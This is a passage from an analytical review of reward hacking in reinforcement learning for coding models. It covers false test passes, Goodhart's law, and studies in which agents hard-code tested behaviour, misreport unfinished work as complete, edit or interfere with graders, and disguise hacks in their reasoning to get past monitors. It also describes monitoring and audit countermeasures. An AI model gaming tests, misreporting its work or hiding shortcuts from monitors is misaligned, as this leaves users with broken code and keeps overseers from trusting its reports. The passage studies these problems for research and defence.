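The theory also predicts that when several solutions earn equal rewards, the one the model wrote most often at the start will come to dominate, because training reinforces it most often. Applying this to false passes is an inference, but it suggests that the number of correct approaches matters. The 70 correct programs easily outnumber the 5 false passes if they all take one approach, but if they divide evenly among 20 approaches, each approach has only 3.5 programs, and 5 false passes that share one mistake would be the most common kind. A real model is unlikely to follow this arithmetic exactly, since practice at one correct approach probably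 helps with others.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested consistent grading errors directly. They trained small models on sums with decimals and deliberately broke the grader, for instance by having it accept any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open its answers with it and still did the arithmetic, mostly correctly. Once nearly every answer earned the reward, the model had nothing left to learn from. When the word was "python", the model began to write Python-like code and make up the output. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracy as 64.3% with "Certainly", 0.6% with "python" and 85.6% with an accurate grader.

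The researchers explain the difference with two quantities: how often the model shows the behaviour before training, and what they call conditional advantage, which is how well answers with that behaviour would score relative to other answers if the grader were accurate. Common behaviours spread in either case, but performance collapses if they accompany wrong answers and only levels off if they accompany right ones. Rare behaviours that accompany wrong answers tend to disappear. By analogy, a careless starting value in otherwise sound code should do limited damage, while hard-coding expected outputs could do much more if the model did this often enough before training.

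These errors were artificial. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) instead used the tests that come with MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. Zhang trained three small models on 250 tasks, rewarding one set of copies with the original tests, about three per task, and another with about 105 generated tests per task. During training, the share of false passes among the rewarded programs stayed level in two models and fell in the third. It did not grow in longer runs with two of the models either. For the main model, the larger suite improved performance on unseen tasks by only 0.20 percentage points, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75. Untrained models already made the same mistakes, so training with the weak tests had failed to remove errors but had not introduced new ones.

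This is reassuring, but the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks were short. The training compared attempts in groups of eight, and Zhang also found that in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false pass. All the positive reinforcement in those groups went to false passes, which could lead to worse results in other training runs. Zhang counted any passing program that failed the larger suite as a false pass, and about half of those in the main model's runs were definitely wrong.

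Groups like this should be most common on hard tasks. With the 70 correct programs and 5 false passes above, only about one group in 20,000 would contain false passes and no correct program. Suppose instead that a task is so hard that the model writes only 2 correct programs in 100, along with the same 5 false passes. Then 29% of groups would contain false passes and no correct program, which is two thirds of the groups in which anything passes. The test suite passes 5 wrong programs in 100 in both cases, but on the hard task they make up most of the programs it rewards.

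Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the kind of error matters more than the error rate, and that the worst errors are false passes a model can learn to produce. They also note that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. They found no studies that trained agents on long tasks, the kind that SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench use.

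### What strict tests teach

Tests can also reject correct programs. If 20 of the 70 correct programs failed because the tests required some unstated detail, 50 correct programs and 5 wrong ones would pass, and the share of passing programs that are wrong would rise from 6.7% to 9.1%. Training would also push the model away from the 20 correct programs that failed.

Egashira and colleagues found that consistent false rejections mostly delayed learning, because the models found ways around them. In an extreme case, the grader rejected every answer written in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while an OLMo model padded its answers with repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models improved at arithmetic after learning these otherwise useless workarounds. But a model can't learn a subject from a grader that rejects every answer on it.

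A coding model has a similar reason to learn what graders expect. Tests that require names missing from the task description, like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, reward the model for predicting the habits of a project's maintainers. This skill has some use in real work, but it differs from following instructions.

Tests can also be strict on purpose. Competition programmers must write code that is fast as well as correct, and a slow program often fails only on large inputs. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models on such problems and varied the largest test that counted towards the reward. Models trained with the full test suite wrote fewer programs that ran out of time or memory than models trained with only small tests. On hard problems, however, they produced more wrong answers and crashes, and the share of these problems solved hardly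 changed. Some of the slow programs also had hidden bugs, but the pattern remained when the researchers reclassified them.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law describes what can happen when people optimize an imperfect measure. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The coding examples below apply those categories.

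| Variant | What goes wrong | A coding example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for luck | A developer picks the best of 20 data mixtures, and part of its lead is noise |
| Extremal | A relationship that holds for ordinary scores fails for extreme ones | A score far above 70% on SWE-bench Pro has to include passes on broken tasks |
| Causal | An action raises the score without raising the goal as expected | A model practises the benchmark's format and gains little elsewhere |
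| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the measure | An agent edits the tests |

The regressional kind is unavoidable with any inexact measure. In the simplest case, a score is true skill plus random error. If skill and error vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a model that scores 10 points above average has, on average, skill only 5 points above average. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the causal kind with a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking. The pupils' scores rise on two tests that were correlated, but the correlation weakens.

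We can't tell from this how bad the result will be. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by an extreme amount. The "Certainly" and "python" experiments look like examples of the two forms, since training levelled off in one and destroyed the skill in the other.

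Goodhart's law helps explain how a model could learn to pass tests with wrong code, but not why it would fail to learn proofs. A test score could remain an excellent measure of correct code while the model learned nothing about proving code correct. To explain that failure, a theory has to describe what happens to unrewarded work.

### Paying for part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a theory of what rewards select for in employment. One of its examples is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

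In the model, a teacher chooses how much effort to spend on basic skills and how much on thinking skills, at a personal cost that depends on both. The employer can measure only basic skills, and only imperfectly. Paying for test scores always draws effort towards basic skills. If the two kinds of work compete for the same hours, the teacher spends less time on thinking skills, but if work on one makes the other easier, paying for test scores can improve both.

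When measured and unmeasured work compete completely for a worker's effort, the best bonus may be none. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a builder whose client can measure whether the job finishes on time but not how carefully the builder works. If the job is worthless without that care, a fixed wage is better than any bonus for punctuality.

The comparison with AI training is useful but imperfect. The limited resources are the developer's computing power, training environments and staff, since a model isn't paid and has no working hours. Proofs also differ from a builder's care because they are easy to measure once a specification exists, so a developer who wants proofs can reward them directly without weakening the reward for passing tests.

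Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the employment model to AI. In their model, an AI system divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, only some of which are evaluated. They prove that the system never puts more than the ideal effort into the unevaluated qualities, and usually puts in less. They call this result inevitable, but their equations make each quality depend only on the effort spent on it, so practice at one task can never improve another. This excludes the possibility that matters most for proofs, that learning to program also helps an AI system learn to prove.

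### A toy model of tests and proofs

A toy model with invented numbers shows how much this possibility matters. A developer has B = 100 units of training effort and spends *a* on passing tests and *b* on writing proofs, so a + b = 100. The results are

test skill = a + s·b

proof skill = b + s·a

where *s*, the spillover, is the fraction of a unit of effort on one skill that also counts towards the other. It lies between 0 and 1.

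If only test scores count, the developer does best by putting all 100 units into tests (a = 100, b = 0). Proof skill is then s·B, which is 10 if s is 0.1 and 60 if s is 0.6. The table compares this allocation with one that moves 20 units to proofs.

| Spillover | Effort on proofs | Test skill | Proof skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 82 | 28 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 92 | 68 |

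The developer makes the same choice whether spillover is low or high, and the reward ignores proofs in both cases. Yet the low-spillover model can hardly prove anything, while the high-spillover model is fairly good at it. Knowing that leaderboards count only tests therefore isn't enough to predict how well models will write proofs. High spillover also reduces the test skill lost by training on proofs, since moving 20 units to proofs lowers test skill by 8 points instead of 18.

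Proof skill also depends on rewards from outside coding. Suppose that s is 0.1 and the developer spends 20 of the 100 units of effort on mathematical proofs, perhaps to do well on a mathematics leaderboard. If half of that effort carries over to proofs about programs, proof skill is 0.1 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 18. That is nearly double the 10 it would be if all the effort went to tests, even though no proof about a program was rewarded.

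In this model, if training doubles to B = 200 and all of it goes to tests, proof skill doubles too, from 10 to 20 or from 60 to 120. It still falls further behind test skill in absolute terms. Proof skill would stay flat only if s were zero, and training on tests would damage existing proof skill only if s were negative.

Real training is surely more complicated. Spillover may be stronger in one direction than the other, and the first hours of practice usually help more than the last. Because of these diminishing returns, even a developer who cares only about tests could have a reason to train on proofs. If spending a units on tests and b on proofs produced a test skill of √a + s·√b, the developer would do best to spend about 26 of the 100 units on proofs when s is 0.6, but only 1 when s is 0.1. A nearly finished proof also earns no credit on a benchmark, so a model could gain a good deal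 of skill before its score rose.

### Whether better tests would be enough

The easiest response to false passes is to write more and better tests. Amrollahi and colleagues agree that developers should do this and that it closes many practical gaps. But they argue that no finite suite can close the gap completely, for two reasons.

A test suite leaves some inputs untested whenever there are more inputs than tests. Even a function that takes a single 64-bit integer has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and checking them all at a billion a second would take more than 500 years.

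The other reason is undecidability. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs do. A test that waits an hour cannot distinguish a program that runs forever from one that needs two hours. A proof avoids this problem because its author supplies an argument about one particular program, and Lean only has to check that argument.

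Both points are correct, but they matter much less for training than for guaranteeing that a program is correct. The first shows that a wrong program which passes the tests must exist, but training can reinforce it only if the model writes it. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, a solution that the model never produces can't spread. So tests can be good enough for training while still falling far short of proving a program correct. If better tests cut the false passes in the earlier example from 5 to 0.5 per 100 programs, the share of passing programs that are wrong would drop from 6.7% to 0.7%. On the hard task, with only 2 correct programs per 100, it would drop from 71% to 20%.

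Undecidability also limits training on proofs, since no method can find a proof for every correct program.

In Zhang's experiment, the original tests inflated the main model's training reward by about 8 points compared with the larger suite, yet replacing them made almost no difference to the model's performance on new tasks. A serious measurement error did little harm to learning in this case, though larger models might exploit weak tests more effectively.

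Better tests would do much less for proof generation. In the toy model, a developer with a perfect test suite would still set b to zero, and proof skill would still be s·B. Better tests might raise s a little if passing them took the kind of reasoning used to find an invariant, but that is a guess. The training argument therefore depends on spillover being low and rewards for proofs being scarce elsewhere, not on finiteness or undecidability.

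## Evidence that models learn to pass tests without doing the task

A model can pass tests with a wrong program because it overlooked a case that the tests also miss, or because it exploited the grader. Only the second is reward hacking. *TestJack* gives an example of each from DeepSWE, and both programs earned full marks. In one task, the program failed when someone assigned a list to itself in reverse order, a case that no test covered. In the other, the tests checked only that some compressed data had become smaller, and the model shrank it by cutting off the end, which left it unreadable.

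### How often benchmark tests accept wrong code

Researchers have worked on this problem since at least 2023, when Liu, Xia and colleagues released EvalPlus, which generates extra tests for benchmarks of short Python functions. The larger suite in Zhang's MBPP experiment came from EvalPlus. SWE-Bench+ (2024) manually inspected the patches (proposed code changes) that one agent had submitted for SWE-bench. According to *TestJack*, the agent's score fell from 12.47% to 3.97% after excluding patches that had passed only because of weak tests or leaked solutions. Because the drop includes both causes, it doesn't measure the rate of false passes. UTBoost (2025) automated the work by generating more tests for SWE-bench, but it writes them before examining any submission, so it can catch only anticipated failures.

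*TestJack* instead wrote new tests for each of 4,487 passing runs by versions of Claude Opus, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each run, an agent based on GPT-5.5 listed the task's requirements, looked for any that the program might violate, and wrote tests for them. It kept a test only if the benchmark's own reference solution passed it. A second agent checked that the task description asked for the behaviour being tested. *TestJack* counted a program as wrong if it failed any of the remaining tests.

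| Benchmark | Passing runs examined | Share counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |
| All five | 4,487 | 34.4% |

DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon have the highest rates, even though both use new tests written to avoid weak ones. Their tasks are also long, so a program has more requirements to miss. The rates may therefore reflect the length of the tasks as much as the quality of the tests.

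Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, got a very different result for DeepSWE. Rajan compared 1,344 passing patches from five high-scoring models with the reference solution by running them. Of these, 542 (40%) behaved differently from the reference on something the task description specified. Two language models screened the differences and agreed that 47 patches were wrong. A stricter review of those 47, also by a language model, confirmed 12 as wrong, called 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. The 12 confirmed patches are 0.9% of the total, compared with a rate of 43.5% in *TestJack*.

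The two studies used different models and runs, but Rajan's 40% before review is close to *TestJack*'s figure, which suggests that they disagree mainly about which differences count as errors. Rajan presents 0.9% as a lower bound, and both studies left the final judgement to language models, so the true rate could lie almost anywhere between 0.9% and *TestJack*'s figure. Even an exact rate would describe only finished models, not whether training had made them more likely to write wrong programs that pass the tests.

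### What agents deliver when they can run the tests

A program can also pass every test without being what the user requested. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild an interactive data table in a different web framework. The instructions required a reusable library, a set of components that other programmers could put into their own applications. The 222 tests could check behaviour only through a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library.

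The researchers ran GitHub's Copilot command-line agent 18 times, half with Claude Opus 4.7 and half with GPT-5.5. In six runs the agent had no access to the tests. In the other twelve it could run the tests and see their names and results, but not their code. In six of those twelve, the researchers also told the agent to treat the tests as an aid and "not as the goal".

Without access to the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. With access, eleven of the twelve runs passed 221 or 222. But in seven of those eleven, the agent wrote some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page, and the library's version was unused or missing. GPT-5.5 did this in five of its six runs with access, and Claude in two of six. In the twelfth run, GPT-5.5 never ran the tests, built a real library and passed 161.

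To confirm that library code was unused, Ma and colleagues disabled it and ran the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, disabling the library's column-resizing code did not change the result of any of the 29 resizing tests. The same change made 12 of them fail in a Claude run whose demonstration page did use the library. Another GPT-5.5 run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, though its closing message described the requested components as implemented.

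Access to the tests clearly improved the table's behaviour, but agents did worse on the part of the request that no test checked, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of employment would predict. The experiment covered only one task, with three runs per model in each condition, which is too few to estimate how often this happens elsewhere. It also does not show why the agents neglected the untested part. Rewards for passing tests could have taught them to, but they might also have inferred from the instructions that the tests mattered most.

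### Exploitable tasks and tainted training data

If rewards do produce such habits, the number of exploitable training tasks matters. Rajan asked Claude models to write patches that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without fixing the problem. A task counted as exploitable if a passing patch behaved differently from the real fix.

| Model writing the patches | Exploitable tasks | Exploitable on an input the issue describes |
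|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the real fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the real fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The rate depends heavily on which model is attacking the tests, so a test suite that is adequate for training one model may be too weak for its successor. Some apparent exploits also turn out to be correct, as the shortest patch that passes may be the right one for a small bug. An earlier version of Rajan's study reported a rate of 28.6% for Sonnet 4, but on three of the 14 tasks the only passing patches were equivalent to the real fix. When Sonnet 5.5 didn't see the fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" matched the fix.

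Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, models solved the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Rajan found that most of this gap disappears when those tasks are compared with others that Sonnet 5.5 could pass at all. This means that exploitable tasks are mainly easier to pass, so the gap is not strong evidence of widespread cheating.

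Wrong fixes that pass the tests seem to occur in training data as well as in deliberate attacks. Rajan examined recorded attempts at SWE-smith tasks that other researchers had used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Those researchers had kept each attempt because its patch passed the task's tests. Of the 873 patches that Rajan ran and compared with the correct fix, 60.7% behaved differently on at least one input, and 19.4% did so on an input that the issue described. A language model judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. The same method gave 5.4% for data from R2E-Gym, another training collection, and 2.3% for a sample of NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces.

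Some of these patches checked for the tests' inputs and returned prepared answers. Others look like ordinary incomplete work, such as one that loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have. Rajan makes no claim about what a model learns from these patches.

### What training changes

To show that a reward caused a behaviour, researchers have to compare a model before and after training, or compare copies trained in different ways. Zhang made such a comparison and found that training on weak tests did not make false passes more common. Zhang also found no sign of a learned trick, because the 55 programs in the largest group of wrong programs were all different.

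*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives models a much more obvious loophole. The model must solve a puzzle by combining the given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. It can edit both the file that states the puzzle and the file that checks the answer, and it earns the training reward if the check passes. The researchers also compute a true score from the original puzzle, but the model never sees that score in training. An attempt counts as hacking if it passes the check but fails the original puzzle.

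They first trained eight open models with reinforcement learning alone. Two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzle, although they had the same loophole available.

The researchers then took the models that had not learned to hack and trained them to imitate solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They kept 15,599 solutions that passed the check, of which about 1.2% (fewer than 200) passed by cheating. The models still almost never hacked after imitation training, but several began to do so within the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking in 96.3% of its answers, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero. In a separate experiment with 2,000 imitation examples, raising the share of cheating examples from 5% to 10% or 20% made hacking start earlier. Khalifa and colleagues also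 report that the hacking carried over to HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions not used in training.

Selecting examples by their test results therefore kept the cheating that later spread. Wrong fixes make up more than 1.2% of Rajan's training sets, but many are just incomplete, and imitating those may not teach a model to tamper with a grader. The loophole is also easy to close, since a developer can run the check from a copy that the model cannot edit.

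In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 14B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,461 hard competition programming problems, with another 163 held out. They used two graders. The lenient grader, which supplied the reward, ran a common Python testing tool in a way that let submitted code interfere with the tool. The strict grader, which was not used in training, ran the program separately on the same inputs and compared the outputs itself.

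Suppose 60 of 100 programs pass the lenient grader and 10 pass the strict one. If those 10 are among the 60, the other 50 earned the reward without returning the right answers. The hacking rate is then

lenient pass rate − strict pass rate = 60% − 10% = 50%.

A program can also fail a strict grader without being a hack, so Hu and colleagues didn't rely only on the difference between the two graders' results. They confirmed a hack only if the program passed the lenient grader, failed the strict one and contained code for one of three known methods of interference. They later inspected 400 of these confirmed submissions by hand, and all 400 were hacks.

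In one version of the experiment, the instructions described the three methods. The lenient pass rate rose during training in all four models while the strict rate stayed near zero. Telling the models not to hack delayed the rise but did not prevent it. In another version, the instructions did not mention hacking, but the models had trained on about 47,000 synthetic documents that described the methods as misbehaviour. The lenient rate again rose above the strict rate in all four models, and confirmed hacks accounted for most of the difference.

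The difference understates the problem in one respect. Both graders used the same test inputs, at most ten per problem, so a program that only stored the expected answers passed both. The researchers found that such programs accounted for most of the Qwen models' strict passes. A program that is wrong only on inputs the tests leave out, like the largest-number program tested only on positive numbers, would also pass both graders and leave the difference unchanged.

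Neither reinforcement learning nor the documents alone produced many programs that passed even the lenient grader. This fits the results of Khalifa and colleagues, where a few examples of cheating made the reward much more dangerous. In both experiments, the reward mostly amplified methods that a model had already encountered. Hu and colleagues also chose problems so hard that these models could rarely earn the reward without cheating. Larger models learn much more about testing tools from their ordinary training, but they can also solve more problems without cheating, so it's hard to say which effect would be stronger.

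*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes reinforcement learning on tasks from GitHub with an internal version of Alibaba's Qwen-Turbo. The team had removed later changes from each project's history and cut off network access where a task didn't need it. The model still found and used existing solutions in 4.3% of its attempts. Those attempts passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall, so the reward favoured them.

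Attempts that used other shortcuts, such as altering the tests or fitting code to the visible ones, passed less often than average. The Qwen team takes this as a sign that its precautions had removed much of the advantage of these shortcuts. But models may use shortcuts mainly on tasks they can't otherwise solve, in which case a shortcut could raise the chance of passing even if its pass rate is low.

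The team then compared training on test results alone with training that also penalised attempts flagged by a monitor. Averaged over SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro, the results were:

| Result | Tests only | Tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Total passed | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained on tests alone would have scored almost eight points higher on a test-only leaderboard, although it solved far fewer tasks legitimately. Late in its training, the share of tasks it solved without shortcuts fell sharply while its pass rate stayed high. Of the studies here, this study gives the best evidence that a realistic test reward can teach a model to pass tests without doing the task.

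Many of the flagged programs may still be correct, since a copied fix usually works. But the model does not practise finding the fix itself, which it will need to do when nobody has published one.

### Monitors, cleaner environments and better tests

The Qwen team's monitor checks the whole record of an attempt: commands, files opened, network access and the final patch. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent examines new attempts for unfamiliar shortcuts, and the team adds recurring ones to the monitor's list. These updates are needed because the model can switch to a method that the list doesn't cover. The low rate of flagged passes may also leave out such methods, because the same monitor both penalised shortcuts and measured them.

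Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal what the model is doing. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with synthetic documents, about 30% of the Qwen models' confirmed hacks came with reasoning that hid or disguised them, compared with nearly 100% for Llama and Gemma. A monitor that checks the submitted code and the model's commands would not depend on the model's explanation.

*MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi, 2026), the technical report on Xiaomi's latest models, reports that earlier versions repeatedly obtained published fixes instead of repairing the code. Before training began, Xiaomi tried to prevent this by deleting later project history and leftover files that could reveal a solution, and by blocking access to outside copies. It then had an agent search for remaining exploits, closed the ones it found, and repeated the search until the agent could no longer exploit any environment.

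During training, Xiaomi audited attempts and gave confirmed hacks a reward of zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final run for both its models, while the larger model's score on DeepSWE rose from 58.4 to 72.6. The audits may have missed some hacks, and DeepSWE's tests miss some errors. Still, the result shows that a developer can raise a coding score substantially with less detected hacking than in Qwen's unmonitored run.

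A smaller experiment by Xiaomi compared training with and without a grading agent that examined groups of attempts. Among passing programs, the agent shifted credit towards those with more precise and maintainable changes. Audits found that the model trained without the agent increasingly hid errors, relaxed input checks and added settings specific to the evaluation. The model trained with the agent wrote smaller patches that stayed closer to the request, and its pass rate kept improving for longer. Training that rewards only passing the tests can therefore make code worse even when the model does not cheat outright.

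Stronger tests have a more mixed record. *TestJack* compares its results with those of SWE-ABS, which writes extra tests for each task before seeing any submission. On three benchmarks, SWE-ABS caught only 9.9% of the failures that *TestJack*'s full audit found. Its tests can also reject valid programs that differ from the reference solution in a detail the task left open.

Rajan found a similar problem when a language model wrote tests to block known exploits. The correct fix failed 61.9% of the 105 tests that gave a clear result. Another language model judged that an unfiltered set of tests had repaired seven of eight exploitable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Basing a model's rewards on tests like these would penalize correct programs and leave many exploits open.

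The remedy is to run every new test on both programs and keep it only if the correct fix passes and the wrong one fails. With this rule, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data. Zhang's results suggest starting with the tasks where the untrained model's solutions most often pass the weak tests but fail the larger suite. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task before training and counted these false passes. The tasks with high counts were largely the ones where training later rewarded false passes, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

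Benchmarks can also remain exploitable after repair. SWE-bench Pro's maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours on a second version, repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 two attempts at each of 100 sampled tasks, one before it saw the tests and one after, and it exploited 23 of the tasks. The same kind of attack succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1, and one of those two required a Lean proof.

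## Whether training for one coding benchmark carries over to other tasks

A model that never cheats and always writes correct code could still be narrow if training for one kind of task doesn't make it better at others. Several groups have trained models to fix bugs in repositories and then tested them on different work. Some found that performance mostly fell, while others found gains even in mathematics.

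### Seven SWE-bench models on other Django tasks

If training for SWE-bench improves programming in general, it should help with other work on the same code. Researchers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, tested this in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*. Django supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so they took one version of Django and made three kinds of task from its methods (functions that belong to a class):

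- **Generation:** write a missing method, given its description and the rest of the file.
- **Completion:** finish a method, given the first half and the code before it.
- **Repair:** find and fix one broken method, given the file and the error messages from failing tests.

Each kind has 3,180 training examples and 359 test examples. To find which tests covered a method, the researchers replaced it with one that does nothing and noted which of Django's tests failed. They also used 341 competition problems from LiveCodeBench. Each model had a single attempt and worked without agent software, which lets a model open files and run commands.

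They tested seven public models that other groups had trained to fix repository issues. The table gives the change in each score, in percentage points, from the model that each group started with.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
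| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Every model improved greatly on SWE-bench Verified, but together they had 18 losses and 10 gains on the other tasks. Only DeepSWE-Preview (unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark) had more gains than losses, and its gain on generation came from a single task.

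Six of the seven models got better at generation, while six got worse at completion and six at repair. The decline in repair is surprising because SWE-bench also consists of fixing bugs. Many of the differences are too small to mean much, since each comes from one run and one Django task changes the score by 0.28 points. The researchers interpret the results as no change in general ability, with occasional losses.

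Some of the losses had little to do with programming. SWE-agent-LM-7B often wrapped its answer in the tags used by its agent software, so the grader couldn't read it. Problems with format or indentation caused 47.2% of the new failures on the Django tasks, and mistakes in the code caused the rest. SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B together account for about 87% of the net loss on those tasks, so the average doesn't represent the other five models well.

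A further test suggests that training on SWE-bench tasks did make models much better at a different task, as long as they could do it as agents. The researchers gave the generation tasks to models running in agent software. Each model received the file's location but not its contents, and had ten steps to open the file and write the method. SWE-agent-LM-32B solved 39.6% of the tasks, compared with 8.6% for its base model. The 7B version solved 24.5%, and its base model solved none.

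The training did not make the larger model much better at writing the method itself. SWE-agent-LM-32B solved 63.5% with 75 steps, about the same as the original model's 64.1% when it was given the file and answered directly.

The JetBrains researchers also trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on one kind of Django task at a time. These are the changes for the 32B model:

| Trained on | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
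|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | +7.0 | −5.6 | −4.5 | −5.3 |
| Completion | +2.0 | +14.5 | −22.8 | −2.9 |
| Repair | +5.0 | −3.4 | +8.9 | −2.6 |

All six trained models, across both sizes, improved on their own task, by 5.3 to 23.1 points. On the other tasks, scores fell in 13 cases and rose in 5. The 7B model trained on completion fell from 52.9% to 19.8% on generation because it had overfit to the output format of completion. The researchers used one reasonable training recipe without searching for the best one, so a more careful developer might avoid some of these losses.

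### Beating an official model on one benchmark

Training for a single benchmark can be very effective if that benchmark is all that matters. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a raw language model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one graphics processor, and told them to raise the score. The researchers repeated this with four small models and seven benchmarks, including mathematics, science and one test of short Python functions.

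The best agent averaged 23.2%, far below the 51.1% averaged by the official versions that the models' developers had trained for general use. In three cases, however, an agent beat the official version:

| Model and benchmark | Official version | Agent's version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, calling software functions (BFCL) | 67% | 89% |
| SmolLM3-3B, calling software functions (BFCL) | 84% | 91% |
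| Gemma-3-4B, science questions (GPQA) | 31% | 33% |

Rank and colleagues expect that a model trained for ten hours on function calling alone would be less general than the official one. That is plausible, but they scored each model only on the benchmark it had trained for, so the experiment doesn't measure what the model lost on other tasks. The 89% also calls for some caution because the agent that achieved it, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, used BFCL's test questions for training in several other runs. A judge model checked for this and, when it caught a run, replaced that run's score with the untrained model's.

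The 23.2% figure dates from March 2026. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several later systems that have improved on PostTrainBench results.

### Gains from bug fixing in other subjects

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report much more transfer in *daVinci-Env*. They built OpenSWE, a collection of 45,320 training environments from about 12,800 Python repositories. The model GLM-4.7 attempted each task four times. The researchers kept its successful attempts only on tasks it solved once or twice, which removed tasks that were too easy or impossible. They then trained two raw Qwen2.5 models to imitate about 13,000 of these attempts.

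The larger model, with 72 billion parameters, reached 66.0% on SWE-bench Verified. It also improved by 12.2 points on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and by 4.7 and 8.1 points on two science benchmarks. Its score on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, rose by only 2.9 points. The smaller model's score on HumanEval rose from 61.4% to 90.5%.

Fu and colleagues suggest that debugging teaches a model to plan and break problems into steps, and that these skills also help in mathematics. But they started with base models, which haven't had the usual training in following instructions and answering in the requested format. Such models can improve a lot just by learning the format. In PostTrainBench, adding a few worked examples to the prompt and removing the chat formatting raised base models' average score from 7.5% to 18.1% without any training. Fu and colleagues did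 not train a comparison model on ordinary instructions, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from better reasoning and how much from better formatting.

Most of the JetBrains comparisons started with models that had already received this training. That difference alone could explain much of the disagreement between the two studies.

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025), an early study from Meta, avoids most of this problem because it started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the model to fix GitHub issues, without running any tests during training. The reward was −1 if the answer had the wrong format, and otherwise a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the text of the model's patch matched the real fix. They trained another copy of the Llama model by imitation, using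 worked solutions based on the same GitHub changes, mixed with general coding and conversation data.

| Task | Original | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short functions (HumanEval+) | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
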